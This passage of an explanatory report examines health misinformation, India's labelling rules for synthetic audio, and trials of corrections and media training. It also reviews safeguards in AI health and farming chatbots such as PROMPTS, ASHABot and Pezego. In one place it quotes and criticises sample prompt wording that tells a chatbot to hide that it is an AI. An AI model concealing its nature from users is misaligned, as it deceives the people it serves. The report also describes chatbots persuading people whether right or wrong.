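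A second Google feature works on cheaper phones, provided they run Android 11 or later. If someone on a call with an unknown contact shares their screen and opens a participating payment app, the phone displays a prominent alert with a button that ends the call and the screen sharing. In November 2025, Google was piloting the feature with Google Pay, Navi and Paytm. A person who cannot read might understand a large red button, but the caller can tell her to ignore it, so a spoken warning in her language would be safer.

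### India's rules on labelling synthetic audio

Since 20 February 2026, India has required labels on permitted AI-made content. According to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, visual material needs an easily noticeable label, and audio must begin with a prominent audio disclosure that it is synthetic. Unlike most warnings about AI, the audio disclosure can reach people who cannot read, if it is in a language they understand.

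The rules also prohibit AI content that misrepresents a person's voice in a way likely to deceive, according to IndiaLaw's *IT Rules 2026 Corporate Playbook*. Large platforms must ask users to declare AI-made content and must verify those declarations, Nishith Desai Associates notes. Removing background noise from a real recording does not make it synthetic, according to official guidance reported by ThePrint. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after they are notified of it.

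Much of this is difficult to apply to encrypted voice notes. A platform cannot check whether a private recording is synthetic if it has no access to the audio, and the three hours begin only after someone reports it. In August 2026 the government asked Meta to have people review suspected deepfakes and to take measures against repeat uploads, according to Free Press Journal's *India Urges Meta To Align Content Policies With Indian Laws*. These measures are much easier to apply to public posts on Facebook and Instagram than to a recording forwarded in a family chat.

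A spoken label is also easy to remove. Anyone can cut off the first few seconds, or play the rest aloud and record it on another phone. India's Election Commission has told parties to put the label within the first 10% of a campaign audio clip, Media India Group reports. That allows six seconds in a one-minute message but only half a second in a five-second one, which is too short for a clear sentence.

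Political parties, companies and charities have reputations to protect, so they are more likely to obey rules requiring a spoken label on AI-made speech than fraudsters who clone a son's voice. If listeners get used to hearing the label, they may take its absence as proof that a voice is real. A label on an honest health message could also put people off good advice, because it shows how the voice was made but not whether the advice is right.

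## What corrections and media training achieve

Suppose the woman with the iron tablets has heard the voice note claiming that the tablets harm babies. A health worker could send her a correction, or a teacher could have shown her beforehand how to question such messages. Researchers have tested both approaches in randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the correction or lesson and who gets something unrelated or nothing. Later differences between the groups therefore probably come from the correction or lesson.

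Many of these trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a gain of 0.3 SD moves them to the 62nd. Several trials measure discernment, or how well people tell true claims from false ones. Doubting everything does not improve discernment, just as it does not improve calibrated trust.

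### Audio dramas in Sierra Leone

Typhoid usually spreads through contaminated food and water, but many people in Sierra Leone believe that mosquitoes cause it, or that it always occurs together with malaria. Health centres reinforce these mistaken beliefs by diagnosing "typhoid-malaria", often without a test, and treating it with antibiotics.

*Debunking highly prevalent health misinformation using audio dramas delivered by WhatsApp* (Winters, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to correct both beliefs among 736 adults in Freetown, the capital. A well-known group of actors recorded two sets of four dramas in Krio, each two to five minutes long. One set stated the false belief and explained why it was wrong. The other gave only the correct facts, because some researchers worry that repeating a myth spreads it. A control group received two messages about breastfeeding. Everyone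 got about a dollar's worth of mobile data to download each episode.

Eight weeks after the first survey, the dramas that named the myth had worked better. The odds of believing that mosquitoes cause typhoid were 71% lower among people sent those dramas than in the control group. They were 39% lower among people sent only the facts, a difference that fell just short of the researchers' threshold for significance. If half of the control group still held the belief, so would about 22% of the people sent the dramas that named the myth and 38% of those sent only the facts. The odds of believing that the two diseases always occur together were 71% and 45% lower, respectively.

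These results are impressive because 30% of the participants heard none of the episodes. Naming the myth did not convince people who had started with the right belief. But 94% of participants had already heard of typhoid-malaria, so this was a weak test of whether repeating a rumour misleads people who have never heard it.

### Text messages in Zimbabwe and Punjab

*Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) reports an experiment run during Zimbabwe's first COVID-19 lockdown with Kubatana, a civil society organisation with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. Kubatana sent one message a week for two weeks, first about social distancing and then about fake cures. Each week, a random half of its mailing lists got the message on Monday and the rest got it on Saturday. A survey sent on the Thursday in between drew 864 respondents over the two weeks. Those who had already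 received the message scored 0.26 standard deviations (about seven percentage points) higher on factual questions than those who had not.

The researchers also estimated how many people were breaking the lockdown to visit friends and family. People might not admit this, so the study used a list experiment. Some respondents saw four innocent activities, others saw the same four plus visiting, and everyone reported only how many they had done. If the first group averaged 2.00 and the second 2.37 (invented figures), about 37% of people must have gone visiting. The estimated share who had visited someone was 37% among people who did not receive the message and 7% among those who did.

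A fall of 30 points after one message is surprisingly large, and the estimate is imprecise. Only 1% to 2% of subscribers answered each survey, and all of them had chosen to hear from Kubatana. Sending more messages may also put people off. Kubatana sent three times as many messages as usual, and four people unsubscribed, a small number, but unusual for the organisation.

*Effectiveness of WhatsApp based debunking reminders on follow-up visit attendance* (Favaretti, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results from a trial of 388 people with high blood pressure in Punjab, India. Many thought they needed treatment only when they felt ill. Half were assigned to receive two written WhatsApp messages that reminded them of their next appointment and corrected this belief. The others got no message.

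Clinic records showed that 21.8% of the first group and 19.6% of the second came back, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The messages did not clearly reduce misconceptions overall, although people became more likely to know how often to take their medicine. Phones did not receive 18% of the reminders, but this did not explain the result. The trial was too small to detect an improvement of less than about 13 percentage points.

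Favaretti and colleagues suspect that patients were applying what they had learned from infections, for which treatment can stop when symptoms end. Two short messages may not be enough to replace such a familiar way of thinking about illness. The same problem could arise with anaemia, which develops slowly.

### Podcasts and texts in South Africa

In South Africa, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent people three fact-checks every two weeks for six months. The trial enrolled nearly 9,000 adults who had responded to Facebook advertisements in 2020 and 2021, and 4,543 completed the final survey. Enrollees were 28 years old on average, 76% lived in urban areas and 89% had secondary education. They had to understand English. The researchers compared four formats with a control group.

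- **Text.** One sentence summarised each fact-check, with a link to an article.
- **Long podcast.** Two presenters discussed the claims for six to eight minutes.
- **Short podcast.** This version lasted four to six minutes and left out some of the checking process.
- **Empathetic podcast.** The presenters of the long podcast added that fear for loved ones can lead people to believe false claims.

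Most recipients also took monthly quizzes that paid more if they knew what the fact-checks had said. In this group, discernment rose by 0.06 SD on stories that Africa Check had not covered, and scepticism about well-known conspiracy theories rose by 0.11 SD. Recipients whose quizzes were about popular culture hardly improved. This is a serious limitation for a charity, which could rarely pay people to follow the fact-checks.

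The texts and the empathetic podcast produced most of the gain in discernment. People followed only about 11% of the links in the texts, so most of the benefit probably came from the single sentence.

### Why audio won one comparison and not the other

*Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), a report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes an online experiment whose results favoured audio corrections. About 1,800 people in India and 2,000 in Pakistan took part, and roughly half passed attention checks. In India, 80% had a qualification beyond high school, and in Pakistan, 73% lived in a household whose main earner had one.

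Participants saw a false claim that suited their political views. They then saw or heard a correction and imagined that it came from a particular friend, relative or acquaintance. Voice corrections attracted more attention and reduced belief in the claim more than text or image corrections did. Text and image corrections did not differ significantly. The researchers also surveyed people in Nigeria, but there they tested only the effect of who sent the correction, not its format.

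The two studies tested very different kinds of audio. The study in India and Pakistan used a voice message that seemed to come from someone the listener knew, and people judged the claim again straight afterwards. In South Africa, the audio was a regular programme by two strangers, and the researchers measured its effects after six months. A one-sentence text was also an efficient way to learn the answers for a paid quiz, at least for people who read English easily.

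Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the empathetic podcast was based on the long one and still did as well as the texts. Its presenters may have sounded more like concerned friends than experts correcting a mistake. That would fit the results from India and Pakistan, but neither study tested the idea directly.

For people who cannot read, it would be more useful to compare kinds of audio, such as a one-sentence voice note and a drama. The South African trial did not include a one-sentence voice note, so it could not show whether the texts worked because they were short or because they were written.

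### Lessons of an hour or less

A correction deals with one claim, whereas media-literacy training tries to prepare people for claims they have not seen yet. Most of the training researchers have tested is very short. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) lists lessons that consisted of a single tweet, written tips or a video of a few minutes.

Guess and colleagues (2020) found that six tips for recognising false news improved discernment in both the United States and India. Amar and colleagues report that the gain in India was 0.11 standard deviations and was confined to urban, English-speaking internet users. Face-to-face tips for people offline had no effect. In Pakistan, Ali and Qazi (2023) combined a three-minute video with personal feedback from an interviewer. Amar and colleagues describe this lesson but do not report its result.

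They also write that every earlier media-literacy trial in the Global South found no effect, but their own figures show that brief lessons have helped some people a little. These figures include the Indian gain and a gain of 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire.

A longer lesson did not help more. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan (2020) studied 1,224 people in Gaya, a city in the Indian state of Bihar, during the 2019 national election. Interviewers visited two-thirds of them at home for up to an hour. They demonstrated how to trace a picture with an image search and use a Hindi fact-checking website, then corrected four false political stories. The other third heard about plastic pollution. About two weeks later, the trained group was no better on average than the other group at recognising false stories.

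Immediately after the lesson, fewer than 5% of participants wrongly accepted either of two stories that the interviewer had just corrected. They evidently understood the corrections, but this did not help them judge other stories two weeks later. The trial did not record whether anyone used the image search or the website in the meantime. Both require data and some confidence with a phone, and an image search cannot check a voice note.

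Lack of schooling may have contributed, since more educated people in the untrained group recognised more false stories. Participants also correctly rejected an average of 9.9 of the 12 false stories, which left little room for the lesson to improve their scores. The trial included only people who had their own phone, WhatsApp and at least six months of working internet, which excluded most of the households that the interviewers approached.

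The training also affected supporters of the governing party, the BJP, differently from other participants. Among stories that favoured the party, trained BJP supporters recognised an average of 0.14 fewer as false, while other trained participants recognised 0.28 more. Both changes were small. Badrinathan suggests that correcting political stories during an election made BJP supporters defend their side.

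### Four months of classes in Bihar

Amar and colleagues returned to Bihar with a much longer course on misinformation, mainly about health. They worked with Jeevika, a state agency, and enrolled 13,592 students from 583 villages, aged 13 to 18 and in grades 8 to 12. Only 11.5% had their own phone, and 19% used the internet. Between November 2023 and March 2024, students in about half of the villages took the course, which had four 90-minute classes with homework in between. Students in the other villages learned conversational English.

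Students could take the course without a phone. They practised recognising emotionally manipulative messages and asking who is qualified to speak on a subject. They learned, for example, to trust the village's ASHA (community health worker) on health. They also acted out a family dinner at which a parent repeats a false claim and a child has to respond politely.

In the weeks after the last class, the trained students' discernment was 0.32 SD higher than that of the students who learned English. Six of the eight test claims were new to the trained students, so they had learned more than a list of answers. At first they also became slightly more doubtful of true claims. Four months later this effect had disappeared, and the gain in discernment was 0.26 SD for health claims and 0.31 SD for political ones, although the classes had avoided politics.

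Repetition is a plausible reason for the students' better result. They had up to six hours of teaching, and each class went over earlier material. But the Gaya trial involved adults, political stories and an election campaign, so comparing the two trials cannot show how much the longer course mattered. The students later succeeded with political stories too, soon after another national election, so the subject alone is less likely to explain the failure in Gaya.

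Some of the gain may also have come from better teachers, because the organisers chose 50 instructors from 400 applicants and different people taught the English classes. Jeevika's reputation and the promise of a government certificate encouraged attendance. Amar and colleagues put the cost at $4.84 per student, or less than $1 using existing schoolteachers and excluding start-up costs. They do not know whether ordinary teachers would get the same results.

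### Belief, sharing and behaviour

A person can stop believing a rumour but still forward it, or know that a medicine is safe but still not take it. The table separates these outcomes.

| Trial | Belief or knowledge | Sharing | Behaviour | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winters and colleagues, dramas that named the myth | Odds of each false belief down 71% | Not reported | Odds of saying they drank treated water to prevent typhoid 2.8 times as high | 8 weeks after first survey |
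| Bowles and colleagues, Zimbabwe | Up 0.26 SD | Not reported | Lockdown visits 7%, against 37% | 3 days after message |
| Favaretti and colleagues, Punjab | No clear change overall | Not reported | No clear change in clinic visits | About 40 days after appointment |
| Africa Check trial, South Africa | Discernment up 0.06 SD | Down 0.11 SD with text or the empathetic podcast | COVID-19 precautions and beliefs up 0.16 SD with text | End of the six months |
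| Badrinathan, Gaya | No average change | Not reported | Not reported | 2 weeks |
| Amar and colleagues, Bihar | Discernment up 0.32 SD, then 0.26 SD | Intentions improved by 0.21 SD | No overall change in willingness to act | 4 months |

Most of the figures on sharing and behaviour come from what people said they did or would do. The Punjab trial is the only one in the table that checked behaviour against records, and it found no clear effect. The other trials may therefore overstate how much behaviour improved. The Zimbabwean list experiment reduces this problem by hiding individual answers, but it still depends on respondents counting honestly.

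These trials give results for at most four months after a programme. In *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, Bowles (2022) registered a plan to survey the South African participants again about nine months after the fact-checks stopped.

In the Shorenstein Center's study, researchers interviewed 60 people in India and Nigeria and identified only four who routinely corrected others: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor. Some Nigerians said that correcting an older or more senior person went against their culture. People in the study were more willing to pass on a correction if it came from a close friend or relative, or from someone who shared their politics.

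The students in Bihar showed the same reluctance. After the classes, they were less willing to pass on a friend's false message but no more willing to tell the friend it was false. Boys and girls improved equally at telling true information from false, but only boys became more willing to take public action against misinformation. The woman with the iron tablets might likewise learn not to forward her sister-in-law's voice note but still feel unable to challenge it.

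### People who cannot read

None of these trials was designed to recruit people who cannot read. In Sierra Leone, 44 of the 736 participants (6%) had no formal schooling, and in Punjab 6 of 388 had never attended school, but even they may have been able to read a little. The Zimbabwean and South African surveys used written messages, which would have excluded anyone who could not read and had no helper.

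The Sierra Leonean trial would be the easiest to repeat with people who cannot read, because they could listen to the dramas and answer an interviewer in Krio. A repeat would also need to include people without WhatsApp. Winters and colleagues began to do this by including 60 people with ordinary mobile phone access in a separate analysis.

The most promising evidence comes from the students' parents in Bihar, who did not take the course themselves. Mothers had typically left school by grade 5 and fathers by grade 9. Four months after the course, the researchers phoned one parent or guardian of each of about 2,000 students. Those whose children had taken the misinformation classes were 0.27 standard deviations better at telling true health claims from false ones. The children may have shared the lessons with them through homework and conversation. These results suggest that teaching young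 people could also help their older relatives, although the published results do not separate parents who could read from those who could not.

### Teaching people to check a chatbot

None of the trials in the table used a chatbot to discuss rumours or taught people to check AI answers. Unlike a recorded drama, a chatbot could respond to a listener's own doubts. But in Jones and colleagues' experiments, conversation made models persuasive whether they were right or wrong, so a chatbot that misunderstood a rumour could strengthen belief in it.

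The Bihar lessons would need changes to help with chatbots. A frightened voice and an unnamed cousin at the hospital are useful warning signs in a forwarded message, but a chatbot can give wrong advice calmly and without citing a source. Learning to ask an ASHA about health claims would still be useful. Teachers could also let people question a chatbot, then show them which answers were wrong, since the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment became harder to persuade after seeing a model's mistakes. A trial would have to test whether that caution lasts and whether people still accept the chatbot's correct advice.

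## Human review and automatic filters in running services

The organisation that runs a chatbot can do some of the checking for users who never learn to check its answers themselves. It can limit the subjects the chatbot covers, give it approved texts to answer from, block dangerous replies, look for signs of an emergency and bring in a person. Careful services combine several of these safeguards, because each one misses errors that another may catch.

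| Layer | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limited subject matter | Questions the service was not built for | Wrong answers on the permitted subject |
| Approved source texts | Many invented facts | Errors in the texts, and advice that suits most people but not this one |
| Filter on questions and answers | Openly harmful content, such as hate speech | Calm, plausible mistakes |
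| Detection of urgent messages | Emergencies described in familiar words | Vague, indirect or badly transcribed descriptions |
| Escalation to staff | Problems that staff see and have time to judge | Everything that never reaches them |

### Limits on subjects and sources

The cheapest safeguard is a written instruction to the model. *Safety, Language and Literacy*, from Dimagi, a company that builds software for health programmes, offers sample wording. It tells the chatbot to keep to its purpose whatever the user asks, and to sympathetically suggest looking for help elsewhere if someone raises an urgent or sensitive health topic. It doesn't name a place to go or include an instruction to alert anyone at the organisation. It also forbids the chatbot to mention that it is an AI, because "the user won't know what that is". This is poor advice for a service with first-time users, who most need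 to learn what is answering them.

Drawing answers from approved texts does more to prevent mistakes. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers Indian health workers' questions in Hindi, by text or voice. GPT-4 composes each answer from government handbooks and other documents that doctors selected. In a pilot with 374 test questions, the chatbot gave nine inaccurate answers and replied "I don't know" to 75. Three of the nine errors came from inconsistencies in the government-approved documents, such as conflicting doses.

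An answer can also match the guidelines but not suit the person. One ASHA believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food, but ASHABot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. Her supervisor agreed with her, while Ramjee and colleagues count the chatbot's answer as correct. However, taking the tablets with food may be better advice for a woman who vomits after each one.

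A service can stop the model from composing answers to the riskiest questions. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers high-risk questions with templates written by experts.

### PROMPTS in Kenya

The charity Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. It began with automated appointment reminders, but women unexpectedly replied with questions. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the service now receives 15,000 questions a day and has about 700,000 users a year. It works on basic phones without internet access, in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two.

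*A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues) explains how an earlier version of the system handled messages in a 2022 pilot.

1. A model sorted each message into one of 58 categories, such as bleeding or back pain. Experts had given each category a risk score.
2. If the model was more than 75% confident, the woman received a fixed reply with information that clinicians had checked. Pregnant women and new mothers got different versions.
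3. The service asked whether the reply had answered her question.
4. "Yes" closed the case, while "No", silence or any other response alerted staff.

Treating silence as a possible failure is a sensible safeguard for people who may lose access to a borrowed phone. But a "Yes" shows only that the woman was satisfied. If the model misinterpreted her question and she believed its reassuring reply, she would answer "Yes" and the case would be closed.

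The current system uses a version of Gemma, Google's openly available model, according to MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*. It flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent. These go into a special queue instead of getting an AI reply, and a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. A team of 18 nurses covers day and night and also audits the automated answers.

In *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, Hamilton describes two women who used PROMPTS. One, who was two hours from the nearest hospital, had a headache, fever and bleeding. The other was nine months pregnant and could no longer feel her baby move. PROMPTS advised both to go to hospital, and nurses phoned afterwards to check that they had received treatment. The Rockefeller Foundation, which published the stories, helps fund the service.

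The best evidence on the effects of PROMPTS is a randomised trial with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities, reported in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Facilities in one group invited women to join PROMPTS, and the others did not. At the time, automated replies handled about 86% of messages, and staff answered high-priority ones within a minute.

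In the trial, women at the PROMPTS facilities scored slightly higher, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, on knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the content of care after birth. The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, the outcome that escalation should influence most. It took place in 2021 and 2022, before the current AI, relied on women's own reports, and was too small to detect effects on health outcomes.

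PROMPTS had no audio for women who could not read during the trial. Jacaranda is now piloting voice features.

### How many urgent messages slip through

NPR quotes AI policy researcher Javaid Iqbal Sofi asking whether anyone would notice if the system treated an urgent message as routine. Suppose that 1% of the 15,000 daily questions are urgent, and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of urgent questions and 95% of routine ones. It would then miss seven or eight urgent questions a day and wrongly flag about 740 routine ones. The 1% and 95% figures are invented for this example.

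| | Urgent | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 150 | 14,850 | 15,000 |
| Flagged | about 142 | about 743 | about 885 |
| Not flagged | about 8 | about 14,107 | about 14,115 |

The detector misses 5% of the 150 urgent questions that arrive each day, or about 8. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 14,850 routine questions, which sends staff about 740 false alarms a day. Only 16% of the flags are correct, because routine questions outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1. If a nurse spends five minutes on each false alarm, checking them all takes about 62 hours a day, or nearly eight full shifts. Eighteen nurses who each work five days a week can fill only about 13 shifts a day.

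The real service flags more messages than this, about 1,050 a day. If about 2% of questions were urgent, a detector that was right 95% of the time would flag that many and miss about 17 urgent questions a day.

Hamilton quotes Jacaranda's technology director as saying that the model classifies the type and urgency of questions with 90% to 93% accuracy. Accuracy alone does not show how many urgent questions the model misses. In the example above, a detector that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate but miss all 150 urgent questions.

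In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) report the two kinds of mistake separately. They work with Noora Health, a charity whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. Software translates each message into English, and a model picks out the symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy. Fixed rules written by clinicians then determine whether the message describes an emergency. For example, burning urination during pregnancy counts as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever.

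On 427 test messages, the system caught 81% of emergencies, and 62% of its flags were correct. The previous system, which gave a model a list of danger signs and let it decide which messages to flag, had caught 57%. Most of the improvement came from writing down the clinicians' rules.

In earlier trials, the system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk. It missed another who was past the date of her planned operation because the symptom list had no entry for an overdue birth. It also raised a false alarm over a hypothetical question about swelling in an unborn baby's lungs, which the model recorded as the mother's own breathing difficulty. Clinicians can correct the rules themselves and have added 48 since June 2026.

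In that time the system has checked 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test. The lower rate may reflect a different mix of messages, but busy nurses may also be leaving wrong flags uncorrected. Nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, though such reports depend on the same busy nurses noticing them. If their marks were right and the system still caught 81% of emergencies, it failed to flag about 5,500 emergencies.

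Failing to flag an urgent message is less dangerous at Noora than at PROMPTS, because Noora's nurses also answer unflagged messages. A woman whose urgent message isn't flagged may wait longer, but a nurse still reads it. At PROMPTS, a message that looks routine may get only an automated reply.

Other tests suggest that 95% accuracy is hard for a detector to achieve. Jha and colleagues' system caught 86.7% of emergencies in a 150-message test. Jagga and colleagues cite *Script Gap* (2025), in which typing Indian languages in Roman letters lowered scores by up to 24 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an emergency, since even Noora's two clinicians initially agreed on only 83% of messages.

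### When ASHABot has no answer

ASHABot sends questions to people only when it cannot answer from its approved texts. Twenty ASHAs in Rajasthan used it for 107 days in 2024, and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs, agreed to help with the unanswered questions. The software combined the nurses' replies once it had at least three relevant ones, and followed the majority if they disagreed. If there were too few replies or a tie, it asked more nurses.

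The chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 of 1,612 clinical questions, and the nurses produced a combined answer to only 19 of those 264. Those answers took an average of 59 hours, by which time the ASHAs had usually asked someone else. The nurses sent no replies after 5 p.m., while the ASHAs sent 37% of their messages between 5 and 9 a.m.

The nurses had reasons to stay silent. They received no pay for the extra work, and some feared leaving a written record of a wrong answer or of not knowing something basic. Others could not tell whether a question about a dose concerned a mother or a newborn, and had no way to ask. Speech recognition also transcribed "BCG", the name of a vaccine, as "BCC", which one nurse took for a vaccine she didn't know. The original recordings sometimes cleared up such errors, but nurses did not like playing them in public.

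Asking three nurses offers limited protection if they share a mistaken belief. Doctors checked new answers before adding them to the approved texts, which at least kept errors from becoming permanent source material.

The ASHAs came to trust the chatbot more than their supervisors. Many first tested it with questions they could already answer, then checked it less and less. Their trust increased when the chatbot replied that it did not know the answer, and when welcome messages named the state health ministry. When the chatbot and a nurse disagreed, ASHAs tended to believe the chatbot.

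This trust is risky because a confident wrong answer never triggers a request to the nurses. Two doctors who assessed samples of the answers gave them average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. One ASHA mistakenly gave two babies each other's vaccines. She asked ASHABot and was relieved to be told that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. The chatbot spared her embarrassment, but a supervisor who never hears of such a mistake cannot check on the children or prevent another.

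### Pezego in Ghana

Ghanaian farmers use Pezego to report pests through an app. The AI drafts advice using a database of permitted pesticides, and an agricultural extension officer, a government adviser to farmers, approves or edits the draft before the farmer receives it.

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 reports that officers had reviewed during training sessions. The officers accepted 116 drafts without a substantive change and corrected or expanded 19. Of those 19 changes, 16 involved the choice or dose of pesticide, and nine added safety advice. Some edits only supplied local brand names, so the share of drafts changed (14%) is not an error rate. The 116 accepted drafts may also contain errors, since nobody independently checked the officers' decisions.

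Li and colleagues also surveyed 30 officers and 36 farmers. The farmers strongly agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more, so a careless approval could do more harm than an unchecked answer. The officers wanted to keep the power to edit drafts, and asked for voice messages in Twi and a way to save reports offline.

Checking every report takes a lot of time. The officers supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, though a few very high answers probably inflate this figure. If every farmer sent one report a month and each check took five minutes, an officer would need 123 hours a month, or about three working weeks.

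To save computing time, Pezego can reuse an approved answer when a new report closely matches an old one. It did this for 59.6% of the 1,240 simulated reports in one test. Li and colleagues don't say clearly whether an officer checks a reused answer again. If not, one officer's mistake could reach many farmers. The slowest replies in this test took about 13 seconds, not counting the wait for an officer.

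### Filters outside English

Automatic filters can check every message without waiting for a person. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for English and ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. The filter labels both the question and the answer as safe or unsafe. With 4 billion parameters, it is small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers.

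Bramhecha and colleagues report that the filter outperformed CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual filter, and also worked in six languages it was not trained on, including Dogri and Konkani. It flagged none of the harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal.

These are good results, but the training text came mostly from machine translation of English and Hindi examples. Such text may contain few of the spelling mistakes, mixed languages and local euphemisms found in real messages. The examples also concentrate on harms such as violence, hate speech, self-harm and attempts to override a model's rules. A polite reply that wrongly tells a pregnant woman to stop her iron tablets until the birth does not resemble these examples, and detecting the mistake requires medical knowledge or approved guidelines to check it against.

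A filter that follows a written policy can be adapted to such cases, but its verdicts may depend on the language of the policy. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested this with 30 questions that might arise in asylum cases, each in English and Farsi. Three models answered the questions, and three filters judged each answer twice, under English and Farsi versions of the same policy, which should have produced identical verdicts.

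Glider's score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of each model's 60 answers. GPT-5-nano's verdict switched between pass and fail for 6 to 13. FlowJudge's score changed substantially for at most two, but it was also lenient, so its scores may have been consistent only because it approved nearly everything. Glider and FlowJudge each ran only once, so some of the changes could be random.

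Glider's explanations mentioned names that did not appear in the answers, and one assumed without evidence that the user was Syrian. The filters also confidently judged facts they could not check. When a rejected asylum seeker asked how long there was to appeal, the models gave inconsistent deadlines of around 15 and 30 days, yet FlowJudge described answers to this question as factual.

Glider's scores were closer to a bilingual reviewer's when the policy was in English. This fits UbuntuGuard's results for African languages. A charity that starts with an English policy still needs native speakers to check a sample of the verdicts.

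### Cost, workload and privacy

Software accounts for little of the cost of careful review. Noora's detector costs about 0.09 cents per message, not counting translation, so checking all 152,421 messages cost about $140. Hamilton put the total cost of PROMPTS at 74 cents per mother in about 2025, when a dozen nurses handled the 30% of questions that the AI passed on. NPR notes that human staff improve the service's accuracy but raise its cost.

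A service can reduce nurses' workload by letting users correct a faulty transcript before a nurse sees it. Ramjee and colleagues also suggest limiting how many questions each nurse receives, and note that another health chatbot paid its experts. Cutting false alarms helps too, provided the service tracks missed emergencies. Staff could regularly read a random sample of unflagged messages, since users will not report a mistake they have not noticed.

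Human review also means that more people read private questions. Some ASHAs avoided sensitive subjects because they thought Khushi Baby, the charity running ASHABot, might be watching. One typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she believed the male field worker who had introduced her to the chatbot was answering. Another was afraid to ask about domestic violence in case someone traced the question to her. Ramjee and colleagues call the fear of monitoring mistaken, but also report that researchers and Khushi Baby staff monitored the questions throughout. The supervisors did not see who had asked each question.

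The services differ in what they do with messages afterwards. Jacaranda trained its AI on millions of conversations with mothers, which probably helps it understand how women describe symptoms. Noora does not use patient data for training, and its agreements with the government forbid sending the data to commercial labelling firms. Before she asks her first question, a user should hear in her own language whether people may read her messages and whether the organisation will keep them.

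### When no one is on duty

PROMPTS has nurses at night, but many charities cannot afford them. A service without night staff should send an urgent instruction immediately instead of leaving the user's message in a queue. Clinicians can prepare and record the instruction in each language in advance, and name the nearest facility open at night.

The reply should also state when a person will next read messages. A bleeding woman who is told "A nurse will contact you soon" could decide to wait at home until morning. Advice that needs a person's approval, such as a pesticide dose, can usually wait until the officer is back, as long as the farmer knows about the delay.

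In the morning, staff should phone people whose messages were flagged first. Someone else may answer a shared phone, so the caller should ask for the person who sent the message and check that she can talk before mentioning her question.

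## How safety evaluation should change

Most published safety tests send a typed question to a model and label the reply. The woman with the iron tablets can also be harmed by a faulty transcript, a referral she cannot follow, a warning nobody reads to her or an alert that no nurse sees. To test for these dangers, an evaluation has to cover every step from her voice note to what she does about the answer.

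Suppose a charity plans a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women who speak Hindi or Telugu. It could evaluate the service in eight steps, running the cheap tests before those that involve patients. The charity and its results are invented.

1. Collect real questions, with consent.
2. Record them as speech from many kinds of speaker.
3. Have native speakers write further questions and score the replies.
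4. Score comprehension, accuracy, harm and suitable refusal separately.
5. Test the whole service, not just the model.
6. Test whether women understand the answers and resist wrong ones.
7. Compare the service with existing help in a field trial.
8. Keep checking after launch.

### Real questions and varied voices

A charity that has not launched its chatbot has no user messages to test it with, but it can ask ASHAs, nurses and helpline staff what women want to know and how they ask. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes a large project of this kind by Microsoft, the data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers interviewed 14 Indian civil society organisations, seven of which already ran chatbots. Paid native speakers then wrote 23,785 questions about health, law, education and money in 11 languages, including Indian English. In one, a woman wanted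 to change doctors without awkwardness because her gynaecologist told her mother everything. Reviewers rejected any that sounded like exam questions.

Translated safety tests rarely include local problems. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in parts of the West. A health test translated from English may therefore leave out questions that Indian users have about the disease.

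MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, commissioned 2,000 Hindi test prompts from Tattle, an Indian civic technology group. Tattle's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) compares them with a sample from another supplier, whose prompts about hate had clearly come from American English. Several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India, and the Hindi was too formal. Tattle worked with 24 experts, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, who wrote about 850 of its 2,000 prompts. Tattle's staff wrote most of the rest from the experts' ideas and templates.

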